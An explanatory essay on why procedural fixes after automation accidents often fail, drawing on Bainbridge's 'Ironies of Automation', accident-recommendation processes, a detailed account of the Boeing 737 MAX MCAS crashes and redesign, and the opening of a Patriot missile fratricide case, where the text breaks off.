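# Why procedural fixes after an automation accident often fail to prevent the next one

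## Automation, its operators and what follows an accident

After an accident with an automated system, the organisation in charge normally takes *corrective action*, which means changing something so that the accident will not happen again. Very often this is a procedural change, such as a new instruction, an extra check or a reminder at the start of the shift. Sometimes these changes work, but often another accident follows that they were supposed to prevent, or would have prevented if somebody had understood the earlier one better. An invented example can introduce most of the terms needed to explain why some changes work and others fail.

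In a chemical plant, a controller keeps a tank of reacting liquid at a steady temperature by opening and closing a cooling-water valve, while one technician per shift watches a panel. In automatic mode, entering 60 on the panel makes the controller hold the tank at 60 degrees. In manual mode, entering 60 holds the valve 60 per cent open however hot the tank gets. A small A or M beside the number shows which mode is active. One night the technician misreads the letter, types 60 and turns to other work, and the tank overheats. Investigators find the misreading within a day, and management adds a line to the operating manual telling technicians to check the letter before entering a value.

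Four months later, the temperature sensor drops out for a second. The controller switches to manual and leaves the valve where it was, as its designers intended. Nobody types anything, so the new line in the procedure doesn't apply, and the tank overheats again.

The technician is the *operator*, the person or team that runs or supervises an automated system. For an AI model, the operator is the staff who deploy and oversee it. The plant runs on *supervisory control*, in which the machine acts and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence, uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition of a supervisor as someone "continually programming and receiving information from a computer" that runs the process. The supervisor acts on the process only through the computer and mostly sees what the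 computer displays.

Automatic and manual are *modes*, settings that change what the same command or input does. Changing the mode can also move work between person and machine. Hawley and colleagues point out that when the crew of a Patriot missile battery switches from semi-automatic to automatic, the computer takes over activities that had been the crew's responsibility.

A *mental model* is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do next. The technician's model was roughly "in automatic, the controller looks after the temperature until I tell it to stop". This was wrong in one respect, but the error made no difference on ordinary nights. The misread letter was the *visible failure*, the specific fault or act that investigators see first, rather than the conditions that made it possible. The later overheating was a *recurrence*, an accident with the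 same underlying cause as an earlier one, even though it looks different. On both nights the operator believed the controller was regulating the temperature when it was not.

### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how operators come to be in this position. She wrote that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them from the system. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the tasks they could not think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. Operators nearly always still have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

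Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. After years of watching a controller do the job, the experienced operator may be a novice again. Knowledge of the process also fades, since people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom theory without practice would fill the gap, and there is now experimental evidence on this question. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. In manually controlled plants, they would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over in a hurry has no time for this, and needs more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong.

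Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone must then notice when an alarm has failed. Bainbridge's more serious point is that even an alert operator cannot verify the computer's decisions as they happen, because the plant installed it to decide faster and weigh more variables than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Operators are also prone to *automation bias*, which is relying on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Together, these problems make operators a rather weak safeguard against the rare failures they are there to catch.

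Adding a line to the manual still leaves gaps, because written procedures cannot cover every possibility. The plant relies on the operator to fill them, and Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then depend on their intelligence. Simulators have a similar limit, since nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to procedures and training themselves. Specialists use them to control variability in human performance, yet few of these measures would work without that variability, because they depend on people's ability to adapt.

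Bainbridge supported her argument with small studies and occasional anecdotes from plants, but she did not count accidents, and some of the research she cited favours automation. In a complex cockpit simulator, for instance, overall control was better with an autopilot than without. The paper therefore gives no reason to think that automation makes accidents more frequent overall. It supports the narrower claim that a design relying on a person in an emergency also removes the practice that would prepare that person, unless someone pays for training to replace it. She did not think training was always the answer. She thought a machine should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap, and that only a reliable automatic response will do where a failure runs its course in seconds. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought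 nobody should build the plant.

### From investigation to closure

Organisations usually learn about such gaps through an accident, and in the more regulated industries a fairly standard sequence follows. Investigators collect evidence and publish *findings* about what happened and why. Based on these, they address *recommendations* to whoever could make a change. The recipient takes corrective action or declines to. Eventually somebody *closes* the recommendation, removing it from the list of open items. Civil aviation has one of the most formal versions. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, the state in charge of the investigation must issue a preliminary report within thirty days and, if possible, a public final report within twelve months.

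*What is a Safety Recommendation?* (2018), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), explains that the branch's recommendations are not binding. AAIB investigators first raise a safety issue with the people who could deal with it, hoping they will act without a recommendation. If the issue remains, a committee considers whether the evidence supports a recommendation and whether it has the right addressee. The addressee must by law reply within 90 days but does not have to do what the AAIB proposes. The AAIB then has 60 days to grade the reply. "Adequate" means that the planned action should address the issue, not that anyone has carried it out. Since 2019 the AAIB has also monitored progress, but it gives no opinion on whether the action works.

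A "closed" recommendation has therefore not necessarily been carried out. For a British recommendation issued before 2019, "closed" may mean only that the AAIB expects no further reply. For later ones, it means that the addressee has completed the planned actions, or planned none and was graded "not adequate". In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) closes recommendations only by a vote of its members, but its *Status Definitions* include "Closed--Unacceptable Action" and a further category for recommendations that the recipient never answered. Some closures do follow adequate action, however. In April 2026, according to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*, the board closed three recommendations from a crash that killed ten people, after judging that the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, had adequately addressed the safety issues.

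American nuclear regulation requires more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 72.172 Corrective action* requires a licensee with a significant problem to determine the cause and act "to preclude repetition". The commission's current inspection instructions, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), require inspectors to check that the plant has chosen some measure of whether its corrective actions were effective. A closed file can therefore mean much more in one industry than in another.

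### Instructions, training and changes to the machine

*Cause Analysis and Corrective Action*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), follows the international quality management standard ISO 9000 in distinguishing *correction*, which removes a detected fault, from *corrective action*, which removes its cause. Putting the tank's controller back into automatic is a correction, so the cause remains and the next shift is as exposed to it as the last one was.

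A *procedural fix* changes the instructions, checklists, rules or approvals that people work under, and leaves the machine as it was. An *engineered fix* changes the machine, its software or its displays. For example, the plant could sound an alarm whenever the controller leaves automatic, or give temperature and valve position separate fields so that no number has two meanings. Training also leaves the machine as it was, and its value depends largely on what is taught. Drilling operators to "check the letter" only repeats the manual, but teaching them what makes the controller change modes by itself would correct their mental model, and might have helped on the night the sensor dropped out.

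The NRC warns its inspectors that solutions limited to procedures or training are "sometimes overused" and suggests design modifications as an alternative. Safety specialists formalize this preference in an *action hierarchy*, which ranks corrective actions higher the less they depend on people remembering and complying.

Some fixes are partly engineered and partly procedural. Suppose the plant's programmers add a software lock, so that the controller rejects any number until the technician has pressed a key to confirm the mode. This is an engineered fix because it changes the machine, and nobody can forget it. But it still enforces the line from the manual, and like that line, it does nothing when the sensor fails and nobody types a number. If technicians learn to press the key without looking, the lock is not much more than a reminder. Except where a specific sequence is essential, Bainbridge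 preferred to check the effects of actions, because such checks require no assumptions about how the operator produced those effects. At the plant, that would mean a device that opens the valve fully whenever the tank passes 70 degrees, in either mode. It would have stopped both accidents, although the technician would understand the controller no better than before.

### Two ways for a fix to fail

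A procedural fix can fail to prevent the same error from happening again because someone forgets the new line, is too busy to follow it, or never reads it. The NRC gives its inspectors an example in which a tagging error leaves a valve in the wrong position. A review finds that a similar error had happened before and that the earlier response had concentrated on training individuals. The plant must then explain why that response was inadequate before it proposes another.

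A fix can also stop an event from recurring but leave its cause at work elsewhere. This is harder to see because the fix does what it was meant to do, and nobody at the tank ever again types a number without checking the letter. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Program* (2022) distinguishes between *extent of condition*, which is how far the actual fault exists elsewhere, such as on other panels with the same tiny letter, and *extent of cause*, which is how far the root cause could affect other equipment, programmes or people's performance. A search for other ways an operator can be wrong about the mode would probably turn up the sensor logic, while a search for other tiny letters would not.

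Engineered fixes can fail in the same way, as two space shuttle accidents show, though neither was an automation accident. After Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA spent 32 months redesigning and requalifying the booster rocket whose joint had failed. It also moved the shuttle programme's management to headquarters and set up a new safety office, though without the direct authority that the Challenger inquiry had recommended. After the redesign, NASA flew 87 missions before losing Columbia in 2003 to damage from a piece of foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) found that practices from the time of Challenger had returned, including schedule pressure and too little concern when hardware behaved unexpectedly. In the board's view, investigations that stop at the technical flaw and the individual's error lead to equally limited remedies, followed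 by "the belief that the problem is solved".

A claim that two accidents had the same cause is weak if the cause is vague, since almost any two accidents can be blamed on something like "poor communication." The NRC guards against this by requiring a root cause to be specific enough that the plant can realistically correct it, and its inspectors' list of common mistakes includes naming only a category of causes. The list also includes treating the violation of a requirement as a cause. An investigation of a third accident at the plant would make this mistake if it gave the cause as "the technician failed to check the letter."

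Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied learning in organisations, named two kinds of response to such a finding. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, explained them with a thermostat. Turning the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees is *single-loop learning*, because the thermostat corrects errors without questioning the setting. It would be capable of *double-loop learning* if it could ask whether 68 was the right setting. At the plant, "check the letter" is single-loop. Asking why one number has two meanings, or why the design depends on a tired person noticing a letter, is double-loop. Argyris had no objection to single-loop learning where the objectives and policies are sound, and most errors are single-loop. He worried that organisations suppress double-loop learning without realising it. He described a newspaper whose executives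 were rivals and installed a new structure and a new financial information system instead of dealing with the rivalry. A year later some errors had gone, but the new system hid the harder ones. He also expected errors to be much harder to identify and correct when a person or department could get into trouble over them, which is usually the case after an accident.

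## What a written procedure requires of the operator: the 737 MAX

At the chemical plant, "check the letter before entering a value" was sound advice, and the technician on the second night would probably have followed it if there had been a value to enter. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, showed how much else an instruction depends on. Between the crashes, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, sent airlines a procedure for the malfunction behind the first one. The same malfunction then caused the second crash, even though the pilots had the procedure and carried out its central step.

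The argument that such fixes tend to fail has four premises:

1. The accident happened partly because the operators' mental model did not match what the automation did.
2. The procedural fix adds an instruction and leaves that mismatch in place.
3. The instruction works only if the operator recognises the situation that calls for it, selects the right procedure, can carry it out in time, and gets the effect its authors expected.
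4. The next event will differ enough from the last one to break at least one of those conditions.

If all four are true, the next accident will get past the new instruction. None of them is safe as it stands, though.

People often work safely with machines they misunderstand. Investigators would find many wrong mental models on uneventful days if they looked, so finding one after an accident explains little. To establish the first premise, they also need to identify an action that a better-informed operator would have taken and this one did not.

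An instruction can repair an operator's mental model if it explains how the machine works as well as what to do. But a mismatch between the model and the machine may not matter. The NTSB takes roughly this view in its comments on the second MAX crash, reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. It argues that emergency procedures are meant to help a crew respond quickly to what it observes, not to give it a deep understanding of the system first.

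The third premise describes what a procedure needs in order to work, but operators sometimes survive without those conditions by improvising a solution that nobody had written down. The fourth premise is a prediction that is sometimes false. A fault can return in nearly the same form, and a procedure written for it is then most likely to work, as when a Qantas crew successfully used a new one on an Airbus A330 in December 2008.

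### Why four good chances make a mediocre one

The four conditions in the third premise are recognition, selection, execution and effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All four then hold about 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656). If the airline drills its pilots in one of them, say execution, until it holds 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all four hold rises only to about 72 per cent (0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.722). For the whole procedure to work 99 per cent of the time, each condition would have to hold about 99.75 per cent of the time.

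The conditions are probably not independent, since the alarm that stops a pilot recognising a problem also makes it harder to choose a checklist. Suppose each condition still holds 90 per cent of the time. If the same crews fail at every condition, the procedure works 90 per cent of the time. If no crew fails at more than one, it works 60 per cent of the time. The true figure can fall anywhere between, but the procedure can never work more often than its least reliable condition holds. An organisation that improves whichever step is easiest to train may therefore gain very little.

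### A system missing from the pilots' manual

The angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, and during development Boeing found that the engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing countered this partly with aerodynamic changes and partly with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust the same surface to *trim* the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without pressure on the control column.

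MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted. It took the angle of attack from one of two sensors on the nose, and moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the reading passed a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches under their thumbs. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches, so a sensor stuck at a high value would trigger the movement repeatedly. The Seattle Times' *Two tragic flights, 12 problems* (2019) reported that FAA officials had believed, from Boeing's initial safety assessment, that MCAS could move the trim by only 0.6 units, when it could actually move it by 2.5.

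Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a failure, assuming that they would readily recognise unwanted trim and run the existing checklist for a *runaway stabiliser*, in which they cut power to the trim motor with two CUTOUT switches and then trim by turning a wheel by hand. On this basis it rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but it did not simulate the bad sensor that might cause the movement, so the pilots saw none of the other cockpit warnings that a bad sensor sets off. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* also describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing did not give the FAA this result.

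Before the first crash, pilots did not know about MCAS, which Boeing had left out of their manual. Pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX had to take a computer-based course, which the FAA estimated took about two hours, but no simulator session. Boeing wanted to limit the training for commercial reasons, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. Habits from earlier 737s could also mislead pilots. On those aircraft, pulling hard on the column stopped any automatic trim in the opposite direction, but Boeing had to disable this feature on the MAX while MCAS was acting, according to The Seattle Times.

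### Two flights in one aircraft

In October 2018, maintenance staff in Denpasar fitted a Lion Air MAX with a refurbished left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. When the aircraft took off for Jakarta on 28 October, the captain's *stick shaker*, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, activated and stayed on for the whole flight. The left and right instruments disagreed about airspeed and altitude. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up several times before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain moved the stabiliser trim switches to CUTOUT, moved them back, saw the problem return almost at once, and moved them to CUTOUT again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand until they landed. The captain then told an engineer about the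 airspeed, altitude and control-feel warnings, but the NTSB's account of that conversation includes nothing about the trim.

The next day the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610, with a different crew and the same false reading. This crew also trimmed the nose back up when MCAS pushed it down. Then they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, during which MCAS stayed off, and retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times. The Seattle Times reports that the captain countered it successfully until he apparently handed the controls to the first officer, who answered the last movements with only short flicks of the trim switches before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

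The two flights partly support the premise about mental models. Neither crew had heard of MCAS and one of them landed, so ignorance of the system was not enough to cause a crash. The captain on 28 October worked out the answer partly by experiment, switching the power off, on and off again to see what changed. That fits the NTSB's point that pilots can respond to what they observe. But the crew of flight 610 also found a remedy when they lowered the flaps, and then they raised them again. If they had known that MCAS worked only with the flaps up, they would have had a very good reason to leave them down.

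### The bulletin and the directive

On 6 November, eight days after the crash, Boeing issued the bulletin *Uncommanded Nose Down Stabilizer Trim Due to Erroneous Angle of Attack* (2018). Boeing explained that false angle-of-attack data could make the trim system push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with the electric trim switches, but it might start again five seconds after they released them. Boeing referred pilots to the existing runaway stabiliser checklist and warned that the stabiliser could reach its nose-down limit unless they fully reversed the movement and moved both stabiliser trim cutout switches to CUTOUT.

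A day later, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018) gave airlines three days to put similar instructions into the flight manual. It listed nine possible signs of the malfunction, including the stick shaker, disagreeing instruments and an autopilot that would not engage. A crew that saw unwanted nose-down trim together with any of these had to run the checklist and leave the switches at CUTOUT for the rest of the flight. The directive required a change to the manual but no training. The FAA published it in December as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) and estimated the cost at one hour's work, or $85, per aircraft.

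These texts told pilots more than "check the letter" would have. The bulletin described the timing of the malfunction, so the fix partly reduced the old mismatch. Levin (2020), in *After first 737 Max crash, why did Boeing's pilot warning fail*, notes that news reports widely identified MCAS within days, although neither Boeing nor the FAA had named it. But the FAA's directive did not mention the flaps, so a pilot who relied on it still could not have known when MCAS would act.

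The checklist's most damaging weakness was the order of its steps. On the MAX, the CUTOUT switches disconnect the pilots' own electric trim along with MCAS. The stabiliser then stays where it is until somebody turns the trim wheel by hand, so pilots need to trim back with the electric switches first. The checklist did begin by telling them to control the aircraft with the column and electric trim "as required", but the FAA put the specific advice in a note near the end, where it wrote that electric trim "can be used" to neutralise the forces before cutting the power. A pilot in a hurry could easily take that as optional.

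The FAA called the directive an interim action, and Boeing was working on new software. On 3 December the FAA finished a formal risk estimate, which the House committee released a year later. The FAA calculated that MCAS could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if Boeing left it unchanged (FlightGlobal, 2019). Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts the figure at 15.4 over about 45 years, or roughly one every three years. According to the committee, the FAA assumed that 1 per cent of crews would not carry out the directive successfully.

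The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft at that point. The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, said the estimate had helped the agency decide how quickly to require a fix. Boeing replied that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's, and that the agency's review board had considered the bulletin and directive sufficient until the software was ready. These answers are reasonable if the assumption that 1 per cent of crews would fail was about right. If crashes rise in proportion to that share, 5 per cent would have meant 77 crashes. Two crews were then known to have met the malfunction, and one had crashed. Neither had the directive, so this doesn't refute the assumption, but it doesn't support a figure as low as 1 per cent either. In 2022 a National Academies panel proposed 13 changes to the FAA's method, though the agency had declined to discuss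 this estimate with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

In February 2019, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed Representative DeFazio and a colleague on the Lion Air crash. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, he called it a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance. The second crash happened less than four weeks after the briefing.

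### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Ethiopian Airlines put the directive into its manuals, and a senior pilot emailed the crews about it within two days of Boeing's notice. On 10 March 2019, flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. Captain Yared Getachew was flying. The first officer, Ahmed Nur Mohammod, had 361 flight hours.

At 08:38, seconds after liftoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, although a wing normally risks stalling at an angle of less than 20. The captain's stick shaker started and a master caution light came on. He tried to engage the autopilot three times. After the second attempt he asked, in Amharic, "What's going on?" The third attempt worked, but the bad sensor had also pushed the calculated minimum safe speed above the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. The autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate towards that speed, and disconnected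 after 33 seconds.

For well over a minute before MCAS activated, the crew faced many of the signs listed in the directive without the unwanted trim that was supposed to tell them which checklist to use. Boeing's heading may have made this worse by describing the problem as one that occurs "during manual flight only". The Ethiopian investigators suggest that the captain may have taken this to mean that engaging the autopilot would make the problem go away. MCAS operated only in manual flight, but the sensor fault was present whether or not the autopilot was on. This is a guess about the captain's reasoning, and the investigators also offer another, that he was following general guidance to use automation to reduce workload. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reads the early attempts to engage the autopilot as a possible sign of mounting stress.

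At about 08:40 the flaps finished retracting and MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain pulled hard on the column but trimmed back for only two seconds. MCAS acted again, and this time he held the trim switch for nine seconds, which cancelled the second movement but not the first. About 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, the first officer suggested the CUTOUT switches and the captain agreed. The crew had therefore recognised the problem, although Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds.

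The crew chose the correct checklist for the trim, but not the others that the sensor failure required. Under the checklists for a stall warning and for unreliable airspeed, they should already have disconnected the autothrottle, which controls engine power, but they never did. The false reading also prevented the autothrottle from reducing power after takeoff, and no warning alerted the crew. The engines stayed at takeoff thrust and the aircraft kept accelerating. The BEA thinks the crew most probably never saw the messages about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. The NTSB had concluded in 2019 that the crews in both accidents "lacked tools to identify the most effective response".

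The CUTOUT switches worked as intended. When MCAS issued a third command five seconds after the captain stopped trimming, the stabiliser didn't move. But the switches also left the stabiliser about 2.7 units out of trim, and the captain had to pull with 80 pounds (36 kilograms) of force to stay level, later as much as 110 pounds. An overspeed warning began at 08:41:21. The captain asked the first officer to try the trim wheel. After four seconds of intense effort, the first officer told him it was not working.

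The manual trim wheel takes 15 turns to move the stabiliser by one unit, so the crew needed about 40 turns. Each turn was extremely hard because the captain was holding the nose up with the *elevator*, the hinged rear part of the tail, and the air pressing on it loaded the whole stabiliser against the direction they needed. Boeing's training manual describes easing off the column to reduce the load, then turning the wheel while the load is low. But easing off lets the nose fall, and the aircraft was only about 1,900 feet above the ground as it passed an altitude of 9,500 feet. The captain also needed both hands to hold the column. At 340 knots, the largest mis-trim investigators could reproduce in a Boeing test rig was 1.5 units, which would need 22.5 turns, and the crew's was almost twice as large.

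At 08:42:47 the captain had the first officer check the master caution, and both read out "left alpha vane", correctly identifying the failed sensor. The captain then said that the pitch was not enough, and the crew apparently switched the trim power back on, which the directive forbade. He made two electric trim inputs of about a second each. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser for another nine seconds, and the aircraft dived into the ground at 08:43:43, killing everybody on board.

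By then, following the directive might not have saved them either. Investigators tried to land in a simulator with the same mis-trim and the switches at CUTOUT, and failed. The crew on 28 October had also used the switches, but only after countering several MCAS movements, so they were probably much closer to in trim when they cut the power. Without instructions, they had in effect done what the FAA later said pilots "can" do, which is correct the trim before using the switches.

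The second accident hardly differed from the first, which fits poorly with the fourth premise, that the next event will be different. The faulty readings had different origins and the Ethiopian one was larger, but both set off the same alarms and the same sequence of trim movements soon after takeoff. Boeing and the FAA had written the procedure for exactly this event. At least in this case, the argument doesn't need the fourth premise, because the conditions the procedure depended on weren't met even when the event was nearly the same.

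### What the investigators dispute

Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022. They gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS due to false sensor data. The contributing factors they listed include the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's failure to evaluate the combined alerts, and training that did not cover MCAS, but none concerns the crew or the airline. They also found that the bulletin and directive "did not have the intended effect of preventing another MCAS-related accident".

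The NTSB objected strongly enough to publish its own comments. It agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but wanted to add the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to manage thrust. It argued that the aircraft would have remained controllable if the crew had used the trim adequately and managed thrust. It also proposed listing the airline's failure to ensure that its crews were ready to use the bulletin and directive as a contributing factor. The BEA made similar criticisms but put more weight on the first two minutes, before MCAS acted. It noted that the airline had distributed the new information only through Logipad, an electronic document system, so it could not check whether pilots had read and understood the material. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, most people accept that design and certification mistakes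 created the conditions for the accident, but some of those involved think pilot performance played an even greater role in what followed.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. The Ethiopian investigators blamed the sensor failure on a manufacturing defect in the aircraft's electrical system, while the American and French investigators think a bird or other object broke the vane. The Ethiopians wrote that Boeing had refrained from clarifying the bulletin when the airline asked, but the NTSB points to a reply of 3 December 2018 in which Boeing told the airline to use the CUTOUT switches. The Ethiopians found the trim wheel extremely hard to turn in a simulator at 220 knots as well as at 340, and concluded that speed was not the main problem. The NTSB holds that the excess speed raised the forces on both the wheel and the column. Since aerodynamic loads grow roughly with the square of speed,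 the NTSB is probably right that speed mattered, but the simulator sessions suggest that slowing down would not have been enough without better use of the electric trim.

The recorded data support the American and French account of what the crew did. The thrust stayed at takeoff power throughout, and the crew used the electric trim very little. An investigation that leaves this out will also miss whatever could be improved in the airline's training. Bernd Kai von Hoesslin, a former Ethiopian Airlines pilot, told Levin that he had quizzed his copilots about the bulletin in the months before the crash and that most could not answer detailed questions. The airline called him a disgruntled former employee and disputed his allegations.

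None of this makes the procedure an adequate fix. If pilots received the bulletin through a document system and nobody checked what they had understood, the problem was in how the fix reached them, and most procedural fixes arrive in a similar way. The FAA had asked only for a change to the manual. A crew could have saved the aircraft by doing everything correctly, as in many accidents, but that is little evidence of how many crews would manage it. In 2019 the NTSB said that manufacturers should stop assuming pilots will respond correctly without examining all the alerts that might accompany the failure. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the regulator expected, Flight Safety Foundation reported.

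### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019. In November 2020 it replaced its 2018 directive with a new one of the same title, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*. Before an aircraft could return to service, its owner had to install new flight-control and display software, adopt new crew procedures, reroute the trim wiring, test the angle-of-attack sensors and make a check flight. The FAA (2022) describes a proposal to remove the 2018 instructions from the flight manual.

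The change to MCAS mattered most. It now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and stops working if they disagree, so a single bad reading can no longer start the sequence that killed both crews. The pilots don't have to stop MCAS after that failure, so their survival no longer depends on the four conditions. The bad sensor can still set off the stick shaker and other false warnings, which makes the flight confusing, but the aircraft stays in trim. MCAS also acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column alone. If another fault triggered MCAS, the procedure would be much easier to carry out because the pilots would have more time and less force to overcome.

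Boeing changed the display software to help pilots recognize a sensor failure. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error that Boeing had known about since 2017, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. The alert now works on every MAX. It probably helps only modestly, because it adds another message to a crowded display and, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing, the FAA and other experts do not consider it critical to safety.

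The new runaway stabiliser checklist requires pilots to reduce the forces on the column with electric trim before they move the switches to CUTOUT. Previously, this was an option in a note. The new checklist is still a procedural fix, but it is better than its predecessor because it reduces the risk that pilots will cut the power and then be unable to trim the aircraft by hand.

In January 2020 Boeing dropped its goal of avoiding simulator training and recommended it for all MAX pilots, and the FAA then required it. Pilots now practise trimming by hand and responding to a false angle-of-attack reading at takeoff, along with the unreliable airspeed it causes. This training addresses both selecting the right procedure and executing it, but only experiments can show how much carries over to a real surprise.

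The rerouted wiring guards against a short circuit that could move the stabiliser even when MCAS and both sensors are working correctly. Such a short circuit played no part in either crash, but it is the kind of hazard people find when they ask how else the trim could run away. The trim wheel is unchanged, so in a runaway from some other cause, pilots still have to use the electric trim before they cut the power, or be strong enough to turn the wheel afterwards.

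## New rules for a weapon its crews did not understand: Patriot

The 2018 instructions for the 737 MAX left the crew of flight 302 with a trim wheel they could not turn. A new rule can also do harm by changing what an old command does. After a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft in March 2003, some Patriot units adopted a precaution against hasty launches. Eleven days after the shoot-down, an officer working under that precaution gave an order that sounded like preparation but triggered a launch that killed an American pilot.

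Patriot defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van. The radar follows objects in the sky, and a computer keeps a record of each one, called a *track*, and assigns it a label, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radars. In the van, a tactical control officer and an assistant watch the tracks on screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an officer there, the tactical director, can order them to engage.

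### A mode with few places to intervene

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise the computer to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the 2005 study of air defence quoted earlier. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points" at which a crew can influence an engagement already under way. The crew can let the computer fight or call off the shot, even after launch, but can do little else to steer it.

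One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard needed little human judgement because it would have fired only in a nuclear war, when the United States would have accepted almost any risk. Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace, where a radar track is more likely to be ambiguous and may well be a friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the logic handled unusual cases too unreliably to be used against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

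In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews had to defend against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for people to manage each step of the engagement, so they switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shoot-downs, and the Army was very pleased with the system after the war. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but by his account it had no effect. The Army then shortened operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

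But the Army had a good reason to keep automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements certainly succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Any fix that made crews slower or more reluctant to fire would have risked some of this protection.

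### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq was descending towards an air base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery shot it down. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, although the battery needed to recognise only those Iraq was known to have.

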